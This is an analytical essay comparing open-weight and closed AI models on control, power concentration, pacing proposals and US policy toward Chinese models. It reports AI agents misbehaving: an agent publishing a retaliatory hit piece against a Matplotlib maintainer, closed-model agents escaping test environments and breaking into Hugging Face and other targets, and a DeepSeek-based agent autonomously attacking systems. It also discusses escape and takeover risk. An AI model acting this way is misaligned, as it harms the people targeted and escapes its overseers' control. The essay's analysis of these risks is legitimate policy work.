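Suppose a clinic downloads an open-weight model and uses it as an agent that orders medical supplies. The clinic can stop the agent by turning off the computer it runs on or cancelling its payment card. Buytaert stresses the importance of an agent's permissions, which here limit how much the agent can spend before anyone notices a mistake. A clinic that rents a closed agent can set the same limits and cancel the card in the same way. Having the weights therefore adds little to the clinic's power to stop the agent.

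The weights help more with seeing and changing what the agent does, as they did with the hospital's triage model. If the agent orders a thousand boxes of gloves instead of ten, an engineer can replay the order and test a correction.

In return, the clinic loses the benefit of a provider that can watch for problems across many customers. OpenAI missed weeks of warning signs even though it has a security team and some of the best monitoring tools available. A clinic with one part-time technician would probably do worse, unless it bought monitoring from someone else or gave the agent very little freedom.

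The person running a model may not be the only one directing it. For SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, researchers at two security companies searched the internet for computers running Ollama, a program for running downloaded models on one's own computer. Ollama normally accepts requests only from the same computer, but changing one setting can open it to everyone. Over 293 days, the researchers found about 175,000 exposed computers in 130 countries. Nearly half had models advertised as able to use tools, for example to run code or contact other software.

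If one of these computers doesn't require a password, a stranger can give its model instructions at the owner's expense. The owner still has the weights but shares control with anyone who finds the machine. SentinelLABS measured how many people were exposed, not how many were harmed. Most of the models were small, so few could have done what OpenAI's agents did.

### Who notices an open-weight agent, and who can halt it

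SentinelLABS couldn't tell what kind of network hosted nearly a fifth of the computers it found. If one of them runs an agent that attacks a hospital, the hospital may see where the traffic comes from without learning who is responsible. A cloud company can shut down a machine it owns, but a machine in somebody's home is much harder to deal with, and SentinelLABS concludes that no central action could turn off the whole collection. Its count also leaves out models kept off the public internet, which is how a careful attacker would run one.

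People can stop an agent through the services it uses. A website can close its account, a bank can block its card and an internet company can disconnect its computer. None of these measures requires access to the model's weights or help from its developer. But each blocks only one account, card or computer at a time, after someone has noticed the agent, and its operator can start it again elsewhere.

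An AI agent can stay active after publicly attacking someone, as a case from February 2026 shows. An agent called MJ Rathbun submitted code to Matplotlib, a widely used open-source program for drawing graphs, and a volunteer, Scott Shambaugh, rejected it. The agent looked through his past work and published a blog post accusing him of hypocrisy and selfishness. When The Decoder's *Developer targeted by AI hit piece warns society cannot handle AI agents* covered the story, the agent was still active on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and nobody had claimed responsibility.

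The operator later came forward anonymously. Longterm Wiki's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, which summarizes Shambaugh's account, reports that this person had supervised the agent very little and had used models from several providers. It is therefore not a clear case of an open-weight agent, but it does show that using hosted models doesn't ensure that anybody is watching what an agent does. Each provider saw only its share of the requests, and a single unkind blog post is unlikely to look like an attack.

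In a second case, the agent ran on DeepSeek, a model whose weights are public. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported in July 2026 that a hacker in China had built the agent and given it an initial task. It then searched for vulnerable computers, chose targets and tried to break in, and the researchers found no further instructions to it. All of its recorded attempts failed, but the hacker manually stole data from three organisations.

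Unit 42 found the operation because the agent had accidentally made its operator's files public, including the list of targets. The operator was otherwise careful to clean up after attacks, so the exposure was a failure to control the agent. It was also lucky for defenders, since investigators can't count on agents to expose the people who run them.

How much misuse a provider detects on its own service depends on how closely it monitors its customers. The hacker used DeepSeek's hosted service instead of downloading the weights, so DeepSeek could in principle have seen the requests and closed the account. Unit 42 doesn't report that DeepSeek did so. OpenAI's safeguards blocked some of the hacker's requests, and before Unit 42 contacted OpenAI, the company had already disabled an account it believed was linked to the campaign.

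### Why the cases don't show which kind of agent is safer

In all the confirmed break-ins that nobody had ordered, the agents ran on closed models. The most capable agents are closed, and an agent has to be very capable to escape a test environment and break into a well-defended company. A weaker open-weight model might try the same thing and fail, so these cases don't show that open-weight agents are better behaved. GLM-5.3 also repeatedly ignored instructions in Irregular's tests, so there is little reason to expect it to show more restraint than closed models.

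The companies with closed models also had records to search. As with criminal misuse, the known cases therefore depend on who could look for them as well as on which agents misbehaved.

Most accounts of these incidents come from the companies whose models were responsible, and both companies had to revise their first versions. OpenAI said in July that its security team had discovered the activity, and in August it added the warning signs from May. Anthropic changed its explanation of why its models had attacked real targets. Hugging Face, METR and the UK AI Security Institute provide some independent confirmation, but METR's three visitors, two of whom were its own staff, had only six days. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) treats standards for disclosing such incidents as an open question. Nobody can say how common these incidents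 are until developers have to report them.

The test conditions were also unusual, because the developers had told the models to hack something and had switched off many of the models' normal protections. An agent that orders medical supplies is much less likely to attack anyone, so these cases provide very little evidence about the risk in ordinary use.

A fairer comparison would put open-weight and closed models of similar ability in the same sealed environment, give them tasks they couldn't complete honestly and count how often each went beyond its instructions. This may become possible, because OpenAI expects open models to reach comparable hacking ability before long.

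Even without such a test, it's clear that Hugging Face could also have stopped an open-weight agent running on a private server, because it detected and stopped this intruder without knowing what it was. It learned who was responsible because OpenAI investigated and came forward. OpenAI also shut the model down. With a privately run agent, all of that would have been up to a stranger who might not have noticed the attack, or might have wanted it to succeed.

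## Whether wide distribution spreads power or weakens collective control

People as a whole could still lose influence over what AI does to their society even if every clinic, bank and benefits office fully controlled its own model. Two works from 2025 describe how this could happen. The first recommends spreading AI as widely as possible in response, while the second describes a danger that wide ownership might not prevent and could even speed up.

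### Two ways to lose power

Some countries that live on oil neglect their citizens, because the government doesn't need their work or their taxes. Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, expect advanced AI to put governments and large companies everywhere in that position. Their argument runs:

1. States and companies look after people partly because they need people's work.
2. AI will take over that work, starting with junior staff and moving up, until even exceptional talent is no longer worth hiring.
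3. Wealth and power will then come mainly from capital, natural resources and control over AI.
4. Governments and companies that don't need people will have little incentive to care about them.
5. Therefore, unless somebody changes these incentives, most people could lose their power, gradually or suddenly.

To illustrate the second step, Drago and Laine imagine an AI system in 2030 that does a junior employee's work 20% faster and 10% better for $10,000 a year. Most companies would stop hiring juniors before they fired anyone, then stop hiring at the next level up when a better system arrived. They accept that regulation, unions or high costs could slow this down.

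Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, reach a similar conclusion without assuming that anyone tries to seize power:

1. Economies, governments and cultures broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees this.
2. People keep them that way deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and also because these systems can't run without human work and thought.
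3. AI that replaces people weakens both kinds of influence.
4. Where a system already rewards harming people, AI may follow those incentives more effectively than people do.
5. Losses in one system spread to others. For example, a company that grows rich by replacing workers can lobby for laws that favour more of the same.
6. Therefore, humanity could permanently lose the ability to command resources or influence its future.

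Competition drives this process. Kulveit and colleagues expect a company that keeps strict human oversight to fall behind rivals that let AI decide, and a country that keeps people in its army and civil service to fall behind countries that don't. Consumer spending now makes up about 70% of the American economy and pay for labour about 60%, so people matter both as buyers and as workers. If both shares fell, the economy could keep growing while responding less and less to what people want.

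The two works also disagree about a remedy. Drago and Laine suggest that governments might need to own stakes in highly automated companies and pay citizens from the profits. Kulveit and colleagues warn that people who live on state payments and pay little tax have less influence over their government. Kulveit and colleagues also admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to prevent gradual disempowerment.

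Both arguments are forecasts. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that these scenarios assume uninterrupted progress in AI. A financial crash or a political revolt could interrupt that progress, and an automated economy that harmed customers and voters might well cause one.

### Whether open weights relieve the pressure

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine oppose concentrating AI, though they say little about who should hold power over any one model. They argue that locking down the leading laboratories or putting a national government in charge, as some propose, is the most likely way to bring about the outcome they fear. A single authority would then control both technological progress and most of the economy, and they doubt it would give that power back. They would rather make wide access safer, for example by screening orders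 for synthetic DNA and monitoring wastewater for new diseases.

Open weights help spread power mainly by lowering the price of AI. Drago and Laine imagine an AI system that can do a skilled job for $20,000 a year. An employer would pay that to replace a worker, but the worker couldn't afford the same system to start a competing business. Easy fine-tuning would also let people sell AI work shaped by their own judgement and know-how.

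But if anyone can download a model, owning a copy earns nothing by itself, because every competitor has one too. The income goes to whoever owns something scarce, such as chips, land, customers or private data. Drago and Laine would answer that a person's taste and local knowledge are scarce. That works as long as customers will pay extra for them. They concede that helping people compete with AI isn't a permanent fix, and they expect it to widen the gap between the most talented and everyone else.

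It is even less clear that open weights help with the competition Kulveit and colleagues describe. Suppose two insurers have staff check every claim. One then lets a model settle claims alone, so it can pay customers within minutes and cut its premiums. The other has to follow or lose business, though neither manager wanted to remove the staff. The pressure is the same whether the insurers downloaded an open-weight model such as Kimi or rent a closed one such as Claude.

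Open weights could make the pressure stronger in two ways. First, a cheaper model makes it profitable to replace people in more jobs and lets more companies start doing so. Second, open weights could help a state replace people who might refuse its orders. Kulveit and colleagues stress that police officers and soldiers can refuse orders, which limits what a government can do to its people. An AI provider can also refuse to serve a secret police force, at least if its own government allows it, but a police force that holds the weights can train the model not to refuse. The same weights help Gladstein's dissident to organise, but the police can afford far more chips.

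Open weights therefore address the first mechanism in part. They mostly don't affect the second, though they probably speed it up a little by making AI cheaper. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang 2026) translates a September blog post in which Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher, expresses both concerns. Liu wants the best AI to be open and cheap for everyone, because otherwise a few companies will control most resources. But he also expects AI to match his programming skill within a year, and he keeps building it, saying he has "no choice but to join the cruel arms race" because rivals would build it anyway.

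### Who makes the models and who earns from them

Three providers handle about 88% of American businesses' API use, according to Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic. People quote this figure more often than any other as evidence of concentration. The World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI* (2026) uses it to argue that a few firms can set prices and terms for everyone, and that a fault at one of them would spread to every business that relies on it. The article's author works for Reflection, which develops open-weight models.

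The estimate covers only API requests. It leaves out models that companies run on their own machines, where open weights would have the most effect, so it is decent evidence that hosted AI is concentrated but weak evidence about AI as a whole.

Other measurements give a different impression. Krikorian (2026), in *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?*, reports that open models do about a third of the world's AI work but collect about 4% of the money. Krikorian is Mozilla's technology chief, and the numbers come from Mozilla's own report. They imply that closed models earn about twelve times as much for the same amount of work:

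(96% ÷ 67%) / (4% ÷ 33%) ≈ 12

Users keep much of this difference as savings, which supports the claim that openness spreads the benefits of AI. It also leaves open-weight developers with little revenue to fund the next model, so they depend on investors, governments or other products.

Chinese models handle 45% to 46% of the tokens that businesses send through OpenRouter, according to Open Source For You's *Open-Weight AI Leaves Washington Facing A Ban It Cannot Enforce*. Neither this figure nor Menlo's 88% counts downloads. The two figures seem to conflict because OpenRouter makes it easy to switch between models, so it attracts customers who shop around for price.

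The power to alter models has spread furthest. Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models by 2025, and Gomes cites research showing that users increasingly publish their own fine-tuned versions and other derivatives. But most of these derivatives start from models that a few companies trained, and the leading open-weight developers are Chinese. An Atlantic Council article reports that in July 2026, President Xi Jinping presented AI as an international public good that China provides.

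A company or country that builds on such a model still depends on its developer for the next one. Lawfare compares this with Ethiopia's telephone network. Ethiopia bought the network from a Chinese supplier without competitive bids and lost its bargaining power. To regain some of it, the country eventually had to split a later contract between that supplier and Huawei. An Ethiopian ministry with downloaded weights would be better off, since it could hire anyone to run them, but it would still be exposed if the supply of new models stopped. Some new Chinese licences already require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and Beijing has reportedly considered limiting foreign access to its best models, according to the House Homeland Security Committee (2026).

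Krikorian thinks power is moving to the software around the model, which determines what an AI product can remember and do. He compares this to tractors that farmers own but can't repair because the manufacturer controls access to the software. A business could download its model and still depend on one company's software to run agents. He advises storing the accumulated data in a portable format and keeping a second model ready for use.

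Openness has therefore spread the ability to run and change models much more than the ability to make leading ones. The chips are even more concentrated, which supports Amodei's view that open weights mostly shift power towards whoever owns the computing power.

### Values that come with the download

The House committee worries that American companies are importing the priorities of developers who answer to Beijing, and that people can adapt and rename a model until its origin is hidden.

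In September 2025, CAISI reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models it tested. This slant can also pass to a model from another country. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) examined a version of Meta's Llama that DeepSeek had trained on the output of its R1 model. The Llama version's answers on some political subjects appeared to be memorised and fitted the party's positions.

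Owners of the weights can retrain a model to reduce this censorship. In February 2025, the American search company Perplexity published R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had retrained on about 40,000 prompts covering some 300 censored topics. Rager and colleagues found that a smaller model in the same series resisted censorship, but a compressed copy again gave refusals in line with the party's positions. People routinely compress models when they are short of memory, so an owner could restore some of the censorship without knowing it.

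These models are now old, and the results don't show how many users remove anything. A company that uses Qwen to answer customers' questions about refunds has little reason to test its answers about Tiananmen Square. One organisation can do the work and publish the result for everyone, as Perplexity did, but users still have to choose that version. Closed models also reflect their developers' values, and their customers can't publish a corrected copy.

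### Why a few hosts are easier to govern

If a society decides to slow or forbid some kinds of AI, it has to get everyone who could break the rule to obey it. Open weights increase the number of people who could break it.

How much this matters depends on how much harm one violation does. Suppose that every holder of a model that could help create a pandemic has a 99.9% chance of obeying a ban, and that they decide independently. The chance that all of them obey is:

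5 hosts: 0.999^5 ≈ 99.5%

10,000 holders: 0.999^10,000 ≈ 0.005%

With 10,000 holders, somebody is almost certain to break the ban. If one violation can kill millions, it has failed.

Most rules can work without perfect compliance. A law could require every insurer to have a person review each rejected claim. If 95% complied, nearly all customers would benefit, and compliant insurers would lose much less business to the others. Inspectors could enforce the law by visiting insurers, whether the model was open or closed. The law would also counter the competition that Kulveit and colleagues describe, since no insurer could win customers by dropping its staff. Open weights are a serious obstacle to bans on catastrophic uses, but a much smaller one to rules about how known organisations make decisions.

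In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says he knows of no good solution to gradual disempowerment, and he thinks the problem is worst for people who reject on principle every way humans might jointly steer the future. Drago and Laine support some collective control, including stronger democracies and a ban on AI systems owning assets or sitting on company boards, but they fear that governments would take emergency powers after an AI disaster and keep them.

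Drago and Laine also argue that wide access could protect people from an AI system that tries to seize power, because that system would face many other capable ones. They accept that this protection fails if one system can improve itself so fast that the others don't matter.

### Amodei's speed limit

That possibility motivates the latest proposals to slow AI development. In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies asked the American government to support international work on ways to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Their letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, had 1,324 signatures, including Amodei's, according to Willison. The signatories feared that competition would stop any company from slowing down alone. Kulveit and colleagues describe the same pressure, which in this case acts on the AI developers themselves.

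In November, Amodei outlined a law with five parts: risk assessments, outside testing and audits, evaluators inside companies, limits on how fast AI can improve AI, and control over the pace of the most advanced models. He rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to get ahead. The law would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one, according to Parekh's *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (2026). Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait and delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said the 14-day wait could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

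Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14-day wait absurdly short. He had already compared AI development to driving fast through fog near the Grand Canyon, where the driver needs to stop, not just slow down. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that six more model generations separate the start of rapid self-improvement from a dangerous level of ability. Waiting 14 days each time would add 84 days, while the proposed law would add 12 to 18 months, a much more serious delay.

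In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asks whether the industry should police itself at all, given that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow. A legal limit would partly address his concern if a public authority set it.

Open-weight developers could undermine a limit that applied only to the leaders. Open-weight models trail closed ones by about four months on average. If a wait set the leaders back 60 to 90 days and the followers kept their pace, the followers would close half to three-quarters of that gap. The actual setback would be smaller, since a company could continue other research while it waited. Amodei seems to accept some catching up, since he wrote on X that his version of pacing would constrain the very best models but not their challengers, "including open-weights".

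But the followers might slow down too. Anthropic says Chinese companies stay within a few months of the leaders largely by distilling American models. If so, they would have less to copy when the leaders slowed, but the gap would shrink if they rely mostly on their own research.

### Whether frontier training is the more urgent problem

Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* gives a reason to worry about the leading companies first. Nobody yet knows how to align AI reliably, so the danger would not be under control even if only big companies had the models. If the companies solved the problem, they would have about six months to warn everyone and prepare before an open model of similar ability appeared. The author is neutral about open weights and sees no need to put political effort into banning them now.

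This argument is persuasive about AI systems that might escape control, because a frontier system would be the first able to escape. The break-in at Hugging Face came from an unreleased closed model. The argument is less persuasive about pandemics, where Amodei expects defences to take years. Six months is also longer than most recent measurements of the gap.

Open weights might even slow progress at the frontier. Gold's proposed law on publishing weights is meant to do this by taking away much of the reward for racing ahead. Dean Ball also expects open weights to slow progress, but he considers that a drawback. He argues that they would reduce the revenue that pays for frontier research, and that governments might end up providing AI. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) replies that his argument is inconsistent, because customers will keep paying for the best models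 if those are much more valuable than free ones. If customers switch, they have decided that the extra ability isn't worth the price.

Krikorian's figures fit that reply so far, since nearly all the money still goes to closed models. But they can't show what would happen under Gold's law, because a company would then have to give away its best model too.

### Washington's argument over Chinese models

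The United States has been debating since summer 2026 whether to restrict Chinese open-weight models. Its options have become milder with time:

- **July.** Officials considered security warnings, limits on government purchases and the Entity List, a trade blacklist, according to *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026). Beijing was considering export restrictions of its own, as Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, reported.
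- **September.** A bill to promote American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones advanced in Congress (The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race*, 2026).
- **October.** The government still hadn't blacklisted any developer over distillation. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, describes a mixture of purchasing bans, support for American models and technical defences by companies such as Anthropic.
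- **November.** Officials discussed making companies state on their websites that they use Chinese models, Reuters reported in *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026). One of them would be Airbnb, whose customer service agent runs on Alibaba's Qwen.

On 20 November, two House committees published the results of a seven-month investigation. They compare Chinese models with network equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which American carriers bought because it was cheap and which Congress later set up a $5 billion programme to replace. They also cite breaches at several large South Korean banks in the autumn, in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. The committees looked closely at Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley,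 2026) reports that these companies used Chinese models for customer assistance, programming and taking inventory. The committees recommend, among other things, building an American alternative and finding out which models are running where.

A complete ban would be unenforceable. Open Source For You reports that American officials acknowledge they can't realistically remove models that people have already downloaded and run themselves. Z.ai, also known by its Chinese name, Zhipu, is already on the Entity List, but people still downloaded GLM-5.3. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls work only at the right chokepoints.

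A partial ban could still have a large effect. Airbnb, a bank or a cloud company would obey a clear law, because it has lawyers, auditors and a lot to lose. That could reduce America's commercial dependence on Chinese developers, one of the committees' main worries. But as Amodei has argued, a ban would do almost nothing about attackers, such as whoever broke into the Korean banks. It would also be hard to apply to a product whose maker didn't know its model descended from Qwen.

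Opponents argue that even a partial ban would be a mistake. Brookings compares it with American tariffs on Chinese electric cars, which it blames for higher prices. An article in Just Security objects that the government would be relying on unproven allegations of distillation, and prefers regulation. The Atlantic Council notes that the government can already prosecute the theft of trade secrets, restrict access to chips and refuse to buy particular models, all without barring companies from running public weights. Disclosure would be cheaper than any of these, and it would tell Airbnb's customers whose model is answering them, which they don't know now.

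### Observations that would separate the claims

Researchers have measured market shares, the performance gap and the censorship in particular models. The larger claims about power rest on argument, but most of them predict something that people could look for:

| Claim | Basis so far | Observation that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Governments neglect people whose work they don't need | Argument, and comparison with oil states | Public spending and civil rights in places where AI profits replace taxes on wages |
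| Competition pushes people out of decisions | Argument | Whether companies that keep human review lose business to similar ones that drop it |
| Owning the weights relieves that pressure | Argument | Whether owners keep more human review than rivals that rent closed models |
| Open weights spread power | Mixed figures on use, revenue and origin | Whether leading providers lose their ability to set prices and terms as use of open models grows |
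| Users inherit a developer's values | Tests of a few models | Tests of the altered and compressed versions that businesses actually run |
| Open-weight developers would defeat a slowdown | Argument, and a measured gap of about four months | Whether they keep their pace when the leaders slow down |

The third test would be the most useful for choosing between the two arguments, and it would need no new technology. A regulator could ask every insurer in one country which model it uses, whether it holds the weights, and how many rejected claims a person reviews. If insurers that hold the weights had cut their reviewers as much as those that rent a model, wide ownership would have done nothing to keep people in those decisions. Anthropic's delay until January is a small test of the last claim, but a poor one unless its closest competitors also slow down.
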